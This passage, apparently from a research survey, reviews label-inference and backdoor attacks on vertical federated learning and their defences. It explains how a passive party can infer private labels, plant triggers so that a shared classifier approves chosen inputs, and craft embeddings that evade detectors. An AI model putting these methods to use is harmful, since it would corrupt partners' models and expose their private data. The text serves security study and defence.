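In the CIFAR-10 experiment, two parties each held half of every image. The attacker knew 40 of the 50,000 labels (0.08 per cent), four for each class. Its completed model correctly labelled 80.2 per cent of the training images and 63.0 per cent of new ones. The federated model, which used both halves of each image and all the labels, correctly labelled 82.8 per cent of new images.

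To check that the information came from the local model, Fu and colleagues repeated the procedure with an untrained one. These are the accuracies on the training images, in per cent:

| Known labels | With the trained local model | With an untrained model |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 65.5 | 11.6 |
| 40 | 80.2 | 17.0 |
| 120 | 84.1 | 18.7 |
| 320 | 85.4 | 32.9 |

With one known label per class, the attacker correctly labeled about two-thirds of the images. Giving the attacker eight times as many labels as in the main experiment raised its accuracy by only five percentage points.

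The results varied more on other data. On images of breast tissue, an attacker who knew 70 of the 69,181 labels reached an F1 score of 0.76 (F1 combines precision and recall, and its maximum is 1). On records of advertisement clicks, an attacker who knew 100 of 80,000 labels reached 68.3 per cent accuracy. This is close to the federated model's 71.3 per cent, but not far above the 50 per cent expected from guessing between two equally common labels.

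The attack is less accurate when there are many classes. For CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, Fu and colleagues reported only top-five accuracy. With 400 known labels, the true label was among the attacker's five best guesses for 62.7 per cent of training images. When Liu and colleagues re-ran the attack with 400 known labels, its single best guess was right 18.1 per cent of the time, compared with 69.8 per cent in their re-run on CIFAR-10, which has 10 classes, with 40 known labels.

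### Making the classifier depend on the attacker

Fu and colleagues also designed an active version, in which the attacker changes how its local model trains. For each weight, its software compares the current speed of change, $v$, with the previous one, $v_{\text{last}}$, and computes the factor

$$r=1+\frac{v}{v_{\text{last}}},$$

which it keeps within fixed limits. If a weight keeps moving at the same speed, $r$ is 2 and the software enlarges the step. If the weight reverses at half its previous speed, $r$ is 0.5 and the software shrinks the step, so that the weight does not swing back and forth. The attacker's embeddings become useful sooner than the other parties', and the classifier learns to rely on them more.

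On CIFAR-10, this raised the accuracy of the inferred training labels from 80.2 to 84.8 per cent and lowered the federated model's accuracy by only 1.4 points. On the advertising data, it improved the attacker's result by only half a point when the attacker held half of the features. When the attacker held an eighth of the features, the passive version could hardly infer any labels, while the active one reached about 60 per cent.

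A party's influence also shrinks as more parties join. On the breast tissue images, the active attack's F1 score stayed above 0.70 with up to eight parties and fell to 0.64 with ten. It rose to 0.76 when the attacker secretly added two features that other parties also held.

### Where the known labels come from

Fu and colleagues consider a few dozen labels easy to obtain, and suggest that a company could buy them from its own employees. For example, the wearables company could pay staff who had applied to the insurer for the outcomes of their applications. In *KDk*, Arazzi, Nicolazzo and Nocera (2024) call the need for such labels a "strong assumption", and Liu and colleagues argue that a balanced set of them may be difficult or impossible to collect.

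Balance matters because the experiments gave the attacker the same number of examples of every class. If the insurer refused one applicant in 100, the company would have to check about 400 applicants to find four who had been refused. It would also have to know what the insurer was predicting, which the insurer may keep to itself.

If the attacker does have the labels, the active party has trouble stopping it. Adding noise to the gradients, or sending only their largest entries, either failed to prevent model completion or seriously damaged the federated model. On the breast tissue images, for example, withholding enough of the gradient to lower the attacker's F1 score by about 0.3 lowered the federated model's score by about as much. The attacker's local model can predict labels because it was trained to be useful to the federated model, so weakening the attack tends to weaken the federated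 model too.

Newer defences change what the local model learns. In KDk, the active party trains a separate model to replace each label with a set of probabilities, then makes the probabilities of the $k$ most likely classes more similar. Arazzi and colleagues report that this reduced the success of label inference by more than 60 per cent in some cases and hardly affected the federated model's accuracy. *Revisiting Label Inference Attacks in Vertical Federated Learning* (2026) proposes having the active party's classifier do more of the matching between features and labels, so that each local model contains less information about the labels.

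### Recovering labels from a batch average

Some attacks need no labelled examples. Liu and colleagues designed one for the encrypted system, in which the passive party sees only batch averages. It applies when the active party adds up the parties' scores and has no trained classifier.

Consider the last layer of the passive party's model. For example $i$ in a batch of $B$, this layer receives a vector $a_i$ of $M$ features, which the party knows. Let $u_i$ be the gradient entry that would reveal whether the example belongs to a particular class. The party cannot see $u_i$, but it does see the average gradient of the weights for that class,

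$$q=\frac1B\sum_{i=1}^{B}u_i a_i.$$

This gives $M$ equations for $B$ unknowns. Suppose a batch has two examples with features $a_1=(1,0)$ and $a_2=(1,1)$, and the average gradient is $q=(-0.15,\,0.15)$. The second coordinate gives $u_2/2=0.15$, so $u_2=0.3$. The first coordinate gives $(u_1+u_2)/2=-0.15$, so $u_1=-0.6$. The first example therefore belongs to the class and the second does not.

Liu and colleagues prove that the attacker can recover every label if the vectors $a_i$ are linearly independent, which requires a batch no larger than $M$. For larger batches the equations have many solutions, but most are impossible because each example must have exactly one negative entry and entries that add up to zero. The attacker also needs only the signs of the entries. It starts with random guesses for the labels and the other party's scores, computes the average gradient they would produce,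 and adjusts the guesses until that gradient matches the real one.

On CIFAR-10, the attack recovered 97.7 per cent of the labels with batches of 128 examples and 89.3 per cent with batches of 2,048. On CIFAR-100 the figures were 99.9 and 92.2 per cent, so having many classes hindered this attack much less than it hindered model completion. Averaging and encryption therefore offer little protection if the scores are simply added up.

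With a trained classifier, the attacker must also deal with unknown weights. *ExPLoit* (Kariyappa and Qureshi, 2023) also treats the labels as unknowns. *A Taxonomy of Attacks and Defenses in Split Learning* (2025) describes it as refining its guesses step by step. *LEA* (Jiang, Fu and colleagues, 2026) classifies *ExPLoit* as a two-class attack that requires the attacker to know how common each label is.

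### Trying every assignment of labels

Jiang and colleagues propose label enumeration, for an attacker that knows only the type of task and the number of classes, $n$. It works as follows:

1. The passive party uses a clustering algorithm to divide its own records into $n$ groups of similar examples.
2. It lists every way of assigning the $n$ labels to the $n$ groups.
3. For each assignment, it trains a copy of its local model for one round as if those labels were correct. If the active party has a trained classifier, the attacker adds an imitation of it to each copy.
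4. It compares the resulting gradients with the gradient from the first round of real training, and keeps the assignment whose gradient points in the most similar direction.
5. It trains that copy fully and uses it to predict labels.

With ten classes, there are $10!=3{,}628{,}800$ ways to assign labels to groups. Jiang and colleagues estimate that testing them all would take about three years on their computer. A faster version assigns labels to two groups at a time, with $10\times9$ options for the first pair, $8\times7$ for the second and so on. These add up to 190 options, and this version took 82 minutes.

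In the test on handwritten digits, the attacker held 18 of the 28 columns of each image. The faster version labelled 94.0 per cent of the test images correctly when the active party added up the scores, and 82.8 per cent when it used a trained classifier instead. On records of 569 breast tumours, label enumeration was right in 91 to 97 per cent of cases.

On credit records, the attack was about 94 per cent accurate with neural networks, but always predicting the more common label would have been right about 91 per cent of the time, because that label was ten times as common as the other. With a simpler model, the attack was only 81 to 84 per cent accurate, below this baseline.

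Jiang and colleagues also report that label enumeration was 50 to 90 per cent more accurate than earlier attacks when the attacker had no auxiliary data. They compared it with model completion, which needs labelled examples and could only guess without them. The comparison shows that label enumeration needs fewer labels, but not that it is more accurate when model completion has 40 labels.

The attack depends on the labels matching the natural groups in the data. Images of the digit 3 look alike, so a clustering algorithm can find most of them without labels. Applicants an insurer approves may have similar activity records to those it refuses, so clustering may not separate them. When the attacker held only one feature of the credit data, the clusters matched the labels only 48.7 per cent of the time, and the attack was right in 50.8 per cent of cases.

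If the active party has a trained classifier, the attack also requires that the classifier's initial weights all be positive and that the attacker start its imitation of the classifier with positive weights. Common initialisation methods draw positive and negative weights about equally often, so the active party would have to choose an unusual starting point that happened to suit the attacker.

### What each attack must know

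| Attack | Information from training | Known labels | Other conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct inference | Gradient of the class scores for each example | None | No trained classifier |
| Batch inference | Average gradient of its own weights | None | No trained classifier |
| ExPLoit | Average gradients are enough | None | Two classes, and the attacker knows how common each is |
| Model completion | Its trained local model | 40 of 50,000 on CIFAR-10 | Examples of every class |
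| Label enumeration | Gradient from the first round | None | Task type and number of classes; data that form groups by label; positive initial weights if there is a trained classifier |

The active party can also disguise the labels. Jiang and colleagues suggest secretly swapping them before training, for instance by calling "approve" class two and "refuse" class one, and swapping the predictions back afterwards. An attacker may still sort the examples into groups but no longer knows which label each group has. In 2021, Liu and colleagues had proposed a more elaborate disguise that turns each label into a mixture of several others.

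Neither disguise is designed for an attacker that knows some true labels. Even an attacker that can sort the examples into groups without labels can benefit from knowing a few. One known label can be enough to identify the class of a whole group, and in a two-class task it also identifies the other group's class. If one class is much larger than the other, the attacker may not need any labels.

### From labels to backdoors

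In horizontal training, a client can add a trigger to an example and relabel it. A passive party can't do this, because the active party holds the labels. The wearables company can instead look for customers who already have the label it wants, "approve", and add its trigger to their data. The insurer then trains on the correct labels, but because the trigger repeatedly appears with "approve", its classifier learns to associate the two. Later, the company adds the trigger to the data of an applicant the insurer should refuse, so that the classifier will approve them.

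A backdoor attack requires far less than a full list of labels. Backdoor experiments often add the trigger to 1 per cent of the training data, which would be 500 images on CIFAR-10. Each class has 5,000 images, so the attacker can choose the ones whose labels it is surest of.

In 2021, Liu and colleagues described a backdoor attack that needs as few as one known example of the target class, although they tested it with ten. When an example contains the trigger, the attacker trains its local model with the gradient for a known target-class example instead. The local model learns to treat the trigger as a sign of the target class. This works even with encrypted gradients, because the attacker does not have to read them. At some settings, more than 90 per cent of triggered inputs received the target label.

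### Two attacks called BadVFL

In 2023, two groups independently gave the name BadVFL to their backdoor attacks, which assume very different amounts of labelled data.

Xuan, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Practical and General Backdoor Attacks against Vertical Federated Learning*, assume that the attacker knows one example of the target class. They object that model completion requires many more labels and can begin only after training, when it is too late to plant a backdoor. Their attacker finds more target-class examples during training. It picks five examples in each batch and sends the known example's embedding in place of theirs. If the gradient returned for one of them points in nearly the same direction as the known example's gradient, the attacker concludes that the two have the same label.

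Xuan and colleagues justify this with a linear classifier, whose gradient they give as $W_y$ alone. The full formula also includes the average $\sum_c p_cW_c$, so two examples with the same label have similar gradients only if the model's predictions for them are similar. Sending the same embedding for both makes similar predictions more likely, but the other party's features still differ.

Adding a trigger to the examples found in this way may not be enough, because the classifier could still recognise them by their ordinary features. The attacker therefore replaces those features with those of randomly chosen examples before adding the trigger. The trigger is then the only thing in the attacker's data that reliably predicts the target label.

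Xuan and colleagues tested this with two parties and a trigger in 1 per cent of the training data. These are the attack success rates, in per cent, along with those they obtained for the 2021 attack:

| Data | Xuan and colleagues' BadVFL | Gradient replacement (2021) |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 95.0 | 44.1 |
| ImageNet photographs | 93.2 | 19.2 |
| Breast tissue images | 99.1 | 98.9 |
| Film reviews | 99.0 | 52.0 |

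Accuracy on ordinary inputs fell by 2.4 points on the breast tissue images and by less than one point on the rest. Gradient replacement had low figures, although its designers had reported success with it. Xuan and colleagues attribute the difference partly to how much the method's results depend on which target-class examples the attacker happens to know.

The other *BadVFL*, by Naseri, Han and De Cristofaro (2023), assumes that the attacker has a separate set of labelled examples with the same features and classes as the training data. The attacker runs these through its local model and trains a classifier on the resulting embeddings to infer labels, much as in model completion, but during federated training. It uses the inferred labels to choose a source class and a target class, then designs a small trigger that moves the embeddings of source-class examples close to those of the target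 class, so that the active party's classifier can no longer distinguish them.

On CIFAR-10 with two parties, this attack succeeded on 85 per cent of triggered inputs when the attacker picked the two classes at random and 89 per cent when it chose the best pair. The model's ordinary accuracy fell by 4 and 5 per cent respectively. Naseri and colleagues consider the labelled set realistic because an attacker can collect more images of the same classes. This is reasonable for photographs of cats and lorries, but the wearables company would need activity records from people whose insurance decisions it knew, which it couldn't simply find online.

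### VILLAIN and later variants

VILLAIN, another attack from 2023, also infers which examples have the target label before it plants a backdoor. *A Taxonomy of Attacks and Defenses in Split Learning* describes one way to do this if the attacker knows one example of the target class. The attacker sends that example's embedding in place of another example's and checks how the length of the returned gradient changes. The model's error and the gradient should stay small if the other example is also in the target class, because the substituted embedding fits its label, but the error should be large if it is in a different class. Like the method of Xuan and colleagues, this test relies on gradients for individual examples, which encryption would hide.

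In *Cooperative Decentralized Backdoor Attacks on Vertical Federated Learning* (2025), several passive parties work together to infer labels before joint training begins. Each uses a classifier trained on its own features, so it does not depend on the active party's gradients. The attackers assign an example to the target class only if the number who chose that class exceeds half their total, rounded up. With three attackers, all three must agree, and with five, at least four must. This should remove many individual mistakes, but the attackers still need some labelled data to train their classifiers. After inferring the labels, they can split one trigger among themselves or each add a smaller one.

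*Is the Trigger Essential?* (2026) proposes an attack without a trigger. The attacker averages the embeddings of auxiliary labelled examples in each class, and uses these averages with a clustering algorithm to infer the labels of the remaining examples. The choice of clustering algorithm makes little difference, because a well-trained local model places examples with the same label close together.

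A passive party that knows what the target class's embeddings look like may not need to change what the classifier learns. The wearables company, for example, takes part in every prediction, so it could send the insurer an embedding typical of approved customers whenever it wanted someone approved. How often this worked would depend on how much weight the classifier gave the company's data relative to the other parties' data.

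## Vertical federated learning: the case that attackers have no labels at all

The wearables company can send the insurer an embedding typical of approved customers only if it knows that the insurer is predicting approval and which of its own records belong to approved customers. Most attacks on vertical federated learning assume the attacker has this kind of knowledge. Zhao and colleagues consider this unrealistic, because an insurer can buy the use of activity data without explaining what it wants to predict.

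### What the insurer has to disclose

The companies can agree on terms for training without the wearables company learning whether the classes are "approve" and "refuse", five price bands or twenty diseases. Zhao and colleagues therefore propose a threat model in which the attacker can send any embeddings and use the gradients it receives, but has no labelled examples and knows nothing about the task beforehand, including what the classes mean or how many there are.

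All the backdoor attacks that Zhao and colleagues examined need more information than their threat model allows. Even VILLAIN and the BadVFL of Xuan and colleagues need one labelled example. BackSplitVFL, which adds its trigger directly to the embedding, needs several, and two of the three versions of HijackVFL need the class probabilities from the active party's classifier. Zhao and colleagues conclude that no existing attack is feasible under their threat model. They reach this conclusion by comparing the attacks' assumptions with their own, so it is only as strong as their claim that passive parties know nothing about the task.

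### How an attack could start without labels

Zhao and colleagues also describe what an attacker in this position would have to do. For the wearables company, the steps would be:

1. Sort the customers into clusters that share a label, using only the gradients it receives and its own embeddings.
2. Give each cluster a pseudo-label (an arbitrary name, such as "group 3") and a trigger of its own, and add that trigger to the cluster's examples during training.
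3. Once the insurer is using the model, send embeddings that contain each trigger and observe the responses. If the insurer approves applicants with the third trigger, "group 3" means "approve".

They did not build such an attack, and each step has difficulties. Gradients separate the classes only early in training, and embeddings only after the local model has begun to learn. The attacker cannot tell in advance when either will separate them, and it also has to guess the number of clusters.

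Several triggers can also interfere with one another. When Zhao and colleagues had BackSplitVFL plant a trigger for each of four classes of satellite image, the attack always succeeded for the most common class and never for the other three. That might be enough for the wearables company if the insurer approves most applicants, but not if the company wanted a rare outcome.

The last step works only if the attacker can see the insurer's decisions. If the insurer does not share them, the company could ask some employees to apply for policies and report the outcomes, but each test would require a real application.

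### Nine attacks under the same conditions

Zhao and colleagues also built a benchmark, BVBench, to compare attacks that earlier studies had tested under different conditions. Most of those studies used CIFAR-10 and gave each party part of every picture, which is not how companies' data differ. BVBench keeps CIFAR-10 for reference and adds five datasets whose features divide more naturally between parties. For each dataset, BVBench runs all nine attacks against the same federated model, with the same optimiser, learning rate and number of passes over the data.

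In the main comparison, the attacks generally ran with the settings from their original papers, including the knowledge of labels that Zhao and colleagues consider unrealistic. The comparison therefore measures how well the attacks work when attackers have that knowledge but the training conditions are no longer the ones the attacks' designers chose. It does not test attackers without labels.

The success rates also need a baseline, which is $1/C$ for $C$ classes. BVBench counts every triggered example that receives the target label, including examples that already belonged to that class, and averages the result over all possible targets. Even if a trigger has no effect, each example receives one of the $C$ labels and so counts as a success for one target. With three classes, the average is 33 per cent.

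These are the rates for five of the nine attacks, in per cent:

| Dataset | Classes | Trigger with no effect | VILLAIN | BadVFL (Naseri) | BadVFL (Xuan) | LFBA | BackSplitVFL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 10 | 10.0 | 9.99 | 15.49 | 57.19 | 26.33 | 88.04 |
| KUHAR (human activities) | 18 | 5.6 | 0.04 | 5.31 | 6.76 | 7.86 | 72.11 |
| PTB-XL (heart recordings) | 5 | 20.0 | 26.34 | 20.38 | 73.60 | 78.37 | 98.84 |
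| Satellite | 4 | 25.0 | 15.10 | 7.92 | 26.23 | 21.08 | 100.00 |
| Vehicle (sensor readings) | 3 | 33.3 | 40.87 | 36.64 | 93.27 | 95.06 | 87.61 |
| NUSWIDE (web images) | 2 | 50.0 | 55.27 | 49.86 | 99.15 | 98.36 | 82.04 |

On CIFAR-10, VILLAIN did no better than a trigger with no effect, and both BadVFL attacks fell far short of the 85 to 95 per cent that their designers reported on the same images. Zhao and colleagues attribute such gaps to the common configuration, since even a different optimiser or one more layer can change the results considerably. Mistakes in rebuilding the attacks could also contribute, because more than half of the methods had no official code and they had to write some of them from scratch.

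Some attacks also damaged the model. On KUHAR, VILLAIN reduced the federated model's average F1 score from 63 to 12 per cent, which an active party would surely notice.

Zhao and colleagues conclude that no attack performs strongly across all the datasets. Their table supports this for most attacks, but BackSplitVFL reached at least 72 per cent on every dataset, far above the baseline each time. Its main drawback was that it lowered the model's F1 score on Satellite by about ten points. Six of the nine attacks exceeded 80 per cent on both Vehicle and NUSWIDE, the datasets with the fewest classes. The benchmark therefore offers little reassurance to a lender with a two-class task whose partner already has a few labels.

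An average success rate can also hide large swings. On Vehicle, an attack called BAEVFL averaged 33.33 per cent, the same rate as a trigger that has no effect, or one that always produces the same class regardless of which class the attacker wants. But in one run its success rate fell from 100 per cent to zero within two passes over the data, and was back at 100 per cent two passes later. The attacker does not control when training ends, so it could not count on training ending when the success rate was high.

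### How accurate the inferred labels must be

In most of these attacks, the attacker infers further labels from the few it starts with, so mistakes in that step could spoil the backdoor. Zhao and colleagues tested this by varying the quality of the labels used in LFBA, an attack that does not need perfectly labelled examples.

On Vehicle, lowering label quality by 20 per cent reduced LFBA's success rate by more than 25 per cent. On Satellite, the attack failed even with the true labels. LFBA's own method of inferring labels worked well on Vehicle but failed on Satellite and PTB-XL.

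A company that bought every label might therefore still fail to plant a backdoor. The results for PTB-XL also suggest that an attack can succeed even with poor labels. LFBA's label inference failed on that dataset, but its attack had a success rate of 78 per cent in the main comparison. A few correctly chosen examples may have been enough to teach the classifier the trigger, but the experiment does not establish this.

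### Labels that do not match the groups in the data

An attacker without labels relies on the classes matching groups it can find in its own data. *Revisiting Label Inference Attacks in Vertical Federated Learning* uses task reassignment to test how much existing attacks depend on this match. The active party keeps the same examples but predicts something else. On handwritten digits, for example, the new task might be to tell odd digits from even ones. On CIFAR-10, one new task merges the ten classes into five, such as "pet" for cats and dogs.

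The study retrained the federated model on each new task and repeated two attacks, model completion and clustering of the embeddings. The federated model stayed about as accurate as before, but the reported accuracy of model completion fell from 93.9 to 18.7 per cent on the digits. The study concludes that the earlier success of these attacks was largely an illusion.

Much of this fall comes from the way the study scales its results. Guessing is right 10 per cent of the time with ten digits and 50 per cent of the time with odd and even, so the study divides accuracy on the new task by 50 and multiplies it by 10. On this scale, even a perfect attack on the odd-even task would score only 20 per cent. Converting the figures back gives the following accuracies, in per cent:

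| Attack | Original task | New task | Reported score | Actual accuracy | Guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model completion, digits | 93.9 | Odd or even | 18.7 | 93.3 | 50 |
| Clustering, digits | 85.5 | Odd or even | 17.0 | 85.0 | 50 |
| Model completion, CIFAR-10 | 29.6 | Five groups | 23.5 | 47.0 | 20 |
| Clustering, CIFAR-10 | 18.7 | Five groups | 17.3 | 34.6 | 20 |

A passive party could thus still tell odd digits from even ones 93 per cent of the time. Merging the digits into two classes preserves much of the match between the visible groups and the labels, because anyone who can recognise a 3 knows that it is odd. A harder test would use a label that does not follow the visible groups, such as whether the writer was left-handed, and an insurer's decisions may be closer to that kind of label.

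On photographs of house numbers, clustering scored 9.6 per cent on the last of the three new tasks, slightly below the 10 per cent expected from guessing. On German traffic signs, its lowest score was 4.4 per cent, above the 2.3 per cent expected from guessing among the original task's 43 classes, although the study describes clustering as falling below guessing there too.

The study confirms that direct inference from the signs of the gradient entries still worked despite task reassignment. This attack requires a system that adds up the parties' class scores. Each party in such a system supplies one score per class, so it knows how many classes there are.

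### Moving layers to the active party

The same study's explanation for its results is that the local models mainly extract features, and the active party's classifier links those features to labels. The study measured the mutual information between each layer's output and the labels, which is how much knowing one reduces uncertainty about the other. The highest value in the classifier was 13 to 307 times the highest in the local models.

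The study also offers a proof that this information increases with every layer, but the proof assumes that the label depends on the features only through the model's layers. This is true of the model's prediction but not of the true label, which exists before the model receives any input. A layer computed from the features cannot contain more information about the true label than the features do. The measurements may instead reflect how easily the estimator could detect label information in each layer.

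The proposed defence does not depend on the proof. The active party takes over some of the layers that the passive parties would otherwise run, so that the local models stop at an earlier stage of the computation. With three layers moved, the accuracy of label inference changed as follows, in per cent:

| Data | Clustering before | Clustering after | Model completion before | Model completion after |
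|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 94.7 | 85.5 | 96.5 | 93.9 |
| CIFAR-10 | 37.9 | 18.7 | 43.2 | 29.2 |
| CINIC-10 photographs | 44.3 | 13.8 | 52.8 | 26.5 |
| House numbers | 73.0 | 20.5 | 83.9 | 64.5 |
| Traffic signs | 55.5 | 36.3 | 79.8 | 64.7 |

The federated model's accuracy hardly changed. The defence was much weaker against model completion, where the attacker uses the labels it knows to retrain what is left of the local model. The defence also shifts risk to the passive parties, because embeddings from a shallower model retain more of the original features. The insurer might then be able to reconstruct customers' activity records, so the study advises against moving too many layers.

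### Learning labels from the predictions

An attacker without labels during training may receive predicted labels afterwards. *VTarbel* (Tan, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes an attack on systems in which the active party returns its predicted label to every party. The attacker behaves honestly during training and has no labelled examples. It knows the type of task and the number of classes, but sees neither the classifier's probabilities nor the other parties' data.

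The attack assumes that the active party has a detector that rejects unusual embeddings. When predictions begin, the attacker first submits honest embeddings for a small, varied selection of its examples and records the labels that come back. It uses these to tune a substitute for the whole federated model, much as in model completion, and to build its own estimate of the detector. For each remaining example $x$, it then adjusts its features to minimise

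$$J(x)=L\big(f(x),\,t\big)+\lambda\,\phi(x),$$

where $f$ is the substitute model, $t$ is the label the attacker wants and $\phi$ is the estimated detector's score for how unusual the embedding is. The first term pushes the prediction towards $t$. The second, weighted by $\lambda$, keeps the embedding from looking suspicious.

With two parties and a detector set to reject the most unusual 5 per cent of training embeddings, the attack made the model assign the chosen label to about 90 per cent of CIFAR-10 test images, compared with 9 per cent when the attacker behaved honestly. The rate was 91 per cent on a set of questions in six classes, but 39 per cent on handwritten digits. HijackVFL, which ignores the detector when optimising its embeddings, had a success rate of zero on every dataset against the same kind of detector.

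The attack fails without the collected labels. When Tan and colleagues skipped the honest stage, the success rate was zero in all four settings they tested. Collecting more labels makes each later attack more reliable but leaves fewer examples to attack. In one experiment on CIFAR-10 with randomly chosen images, the overall success rate rose until the attacker had used about 5 per cent of the test set, or 500 images, and was lower at 10 per cent or more.

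VTarbel does not fit the threat model of Zhao and colleagues, because its attacker knows the number of classes from the start. But the returned labels would soon reveal that number, and the workflow of Zhao and colleagues also needs responses from the active party. Keeping the training labels secret therefore offers limited protection if the insurer gives its partners thousands of predictions. If the insurer returned the predictions as meaningless codes, the attacker would still have to find out which code meant "approve", but one known outcome might be enough to do that.

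### Whether partners can keep the task secret

Other researchers dispute that a passive party would know so little. *Is the Trigger Essential?* considers it realistic for an attacker to have a small labelled set, because the parties work together on the training objective and typically share a few examples before training starts. It adds that an attacker could also buy such a set or find one in public data. Its proposed attack reportedly works well with only one set of auxiliary data. The study of task reassignment is sceptical of existing attacks, but it also assumes that attackers know the label categories and can get some labels by purchase or negotiation.

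Jiang and colleagues argue more narrowly that a passive party will often know the type of task and the number of classes, because it needs some information about the training in order to take part. Their example is a model that predicts whether people in photographs are wearing glasses, which obviously has two classes.

In one real deployment, WeBank, a Chinese online bank, works with invoice agencies to model the financial risk of its corporate clients. An agency would know roughly what the bank was predicting, since the purpose is public. It would not know which clients the bank considered risky, but some defaults become known through court records or unpaid invoices.

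When a task has only two classes, an attacker can infer a lot from little knowledge. For example, the partner of a bank that predicts loan default can guess that the smaller group is probably the defaulters. Jiang and colleagues list three attacks that need no auxiliary data but work only on two-class tasks. Secrecy therefore protects a lender with two outcomes less than it protects an insurer that sorts applicants into twenty risk bands by a private formula.

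Neither side has surveyed what companies tell their partners. Zhao and colleagues show that the active party could withhold the task, but not that it usually does. Their opponents show that a partner could plausibly learn the task. The claim that parties typically share labelled examples also needs evidence, because the labels are often what the active party most wants to protect.

### What defenders need to know

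Researchers who design defences for vertical training also make generous assumptions. Zhao and colleagues examined four defences specific to this setting, VFLIP, VFLMonitor, GBD and UBD, and found that all four depend on clean reference embeddings, meaning embeddings that the active party knows have not been manipulated. Some also require knowing the number of attackers or of target classes.

The insurer has no obvious source of such embeddings. A keyboard company can collect its own root dataset, but the insurer needs the wearables company's model and features to compute an embedding of activity data. If that company is malicious, the reference embeddings come from the attacker. The detector in the VTarbel experiments has the same weakness, because the active party builds it from training embeddings that it assumes are harmless. That assumption is consistent with an attacker that waits until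 training ends, but not with one that plants a backdoor during training.

*VMask* (Tan, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) proposes a defence against model completion that needs a different kind of extra data, a small auxiliary dataset. The active party uses this dataset to train a copy of the suspected party's local model. After each pass over the data, it attacks the copy to estimate how much the real model would reveal. It then hides the most revealing layers, hiding more until the estimated leak is below a limit it has chosen. It hides them by secret sharing, which splits each weight into random numbers that add up to it, so that no party sees the weight itself.

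In their tests, this made label inference no more accurate than guessing and lowered the federated model's accuracy by at most 0.34 per cent on average. But the insurer would presumably need some activity records of its own to train a realistic copy, and it joined the partnership because it lacked them.

Even with the information they require, the four specific defences had mixed results in BVBench. On Vehicle, VFLMonitor reduced the average attack success rate from 74 to 29 per cent, slightly below the rate for a trigger with no effect, but the model's F1 score on ordinary inputs fell from 84 to 63 per cent. Its F1 score on triggered inputs was 32 per cent, because the defence stopped most triggers from producing the attacker's label but did not restore the correct one.

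VFLIP reduced attack success on NUSWIDE to exactly 50 per cent. The model's F1 score was 41.94 per cent both with and without triggers, which suggests it gave nearly every input the same label.

Adding noise to the gradients is a simpler defence that requires no reference embeddings, and it did better on that dataset. It lowered attack success from 83 to 54 per cent, close to the 50 per cent expected from a trigger with no effect. The F1 score fell by only two points on ordinary inputs and reached 72 per cent on triggered ones. But on PTB-XL the noise reduced the F1 score from 42 to 14 per cent, and an active party would have to choose the amount of noise without knowing how strong an attack to expect.

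The active party may also be able to detect the current attacks by comparing the largest entry of each embedding with the values seen in training. Zhao and colleagues found that when an attack was effective, this comparison separated triggered inputs from clean ones almost perfectly, and it worked nearly as well when the active party did not know the labels of the new inputs. However, none of these attacks was designed to evade this check, and VTarbel's results suggest that an attacker who can estimate a detector can often stay within its limits.

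### Which deployments favour the attacker

Whether it is reasonable to assume that attackers have no labels depends largely on what the passive party receives during and after training. Suppose a bank asks a telephone company to help predict loan defaults, adds up the parties' class scores, and returns both the gradients for each customer and the final predictions. The telephone company can guess the task, read the training labels from the gradients, and check the results of any manipulation. It does not need to buy labels, so assuming that it has none would badly understate the risk.

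Now suppose an insurer uses a trained classifier to sort applicants into several unnamed risk bands, encrypts the gradients and keeps its predictions private. The wearables company's records may not fall into groups that match the bands, and the company has no routine way to find out what a trigger does. The threat model of Zhao and colleagues fits this case much better. It would no longer fit if the company could learn the bands of even a few customers, for example from what they paid for their policies.

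## Why a majority bound does not carry over to vertical federated learning

Keeping the labels secret makes it harder for a passive party to aim an attack, but it does not help the active party recognise a false embedding. In horizontal training, a robust aggregation rule can limit the damage from false updates as long as fewer than half of the clients are malicious, or a smaller share if honest clients' data differ. Vertical training has no such general threshold, and one malicious party can be enough for an attack to succeed, however many honest parties there are.

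A majority bound does not carry over partly because vertical federated learning can have very few participants. If the insurer has some features of its own and its only partner is a malicious wearables company, half of the participants are malicious. If the insurer has only labels, the company supplies all of the classifier's input. Adding a healthcare centre, a bank and a pharmacy would lower the company's share of the participants to a fifth, but it would still be the only source of activity data.

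### Why honest parties cannot outvote an attacker

Honest clients in horizontal training all estimate how the shared model should change, but honest parties in vertical training estimate different things. For example, the first entry of the wearables company's embedding might rise with a customer's step count, and the first entry of the healthcare centre's with blood pressure, so a median of the two would be meaningless. *RVFR* (Liu, Xie and colleagues, 2021) describes the difficulty as the lack of any "clear redundancy among the agents".

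Suppose two insurance applicants, Anna and Ben, have the same medical and financial records, but Anna runs every day and Ben hardly walks. When Ben applies, the company that holds the exercise data sends the embedding it would have computed for Anna. The insurer now has the same information about Ben as it would have had about Anna, so it has to make the same decision, however many honest parties also contribute. This argument needs only one malicious party, whereas the corresponding argument for horizontal training needs half of the clients to be malicious.

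The insurer cannot simply ignore the company either. A horizontal server can give a suspicious client a weight of zero and lose only that client's examples, but a vertical classifier expects an embedding from every party at every prediction. Zhao and colleagues note that excluding a suspect typically means rebuilding the whole system, so they consider reducing a backdoor's effect more useful than only detecting it. Reducing the effect is also difficult because the active party does not control the entire model, as Hu, Chen and Wang note in *FILTER*.

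### How overlapping features restore a limit

If the parties' features contain overlapping information, the active party can check them against one another. For example, a customer whose watch records daily runs probably has a low resting heart rate in the healthcare centre's files. RVFR and a later method, *CoPur* (Liu, Xie and colleagues, 2022), use this overlap to derive a limit on the number of malicious parties.

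In both methods, the server trains an autoencoder, a network that compresses its input and then reconstructs it, to learn which combinations of embeddings can occur together. Let $h_1,\dots,h_M$ be the embeddings that $M$ parties send for one customer. The server looks for the possible combination $l$ with the smallest total distance

$$\sum_{i=1}^{M}\|h_i-l_i\|,$$

and gives $l$ to the classifier instead of $h$. Ideally it would change as few parties' embeddings as possible, but that problem is too hard to solve efficiently in general.

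Liu and colleagues prove that the server recovers the true embeddings exactly, despite $q$ malicious parties, under a condition on the possible combinations. Take any two of them and let $v_i$ be the difference between their embeddings for party $i$. For every group $A$ of $q$ parties, the condition requires

$$\sum_{i\notin A}\|v_i\|\;>\;\sum_{i\in A}\|v_i\|.$$

To see why this is enough, suppose the parties in $A$ are malicious and add errors $e_i$ to their embeddings. The total distance from the received embeddings to the true combination is $\sum_{i\in A}\|e_i\|$. The distance to any other possible combination is

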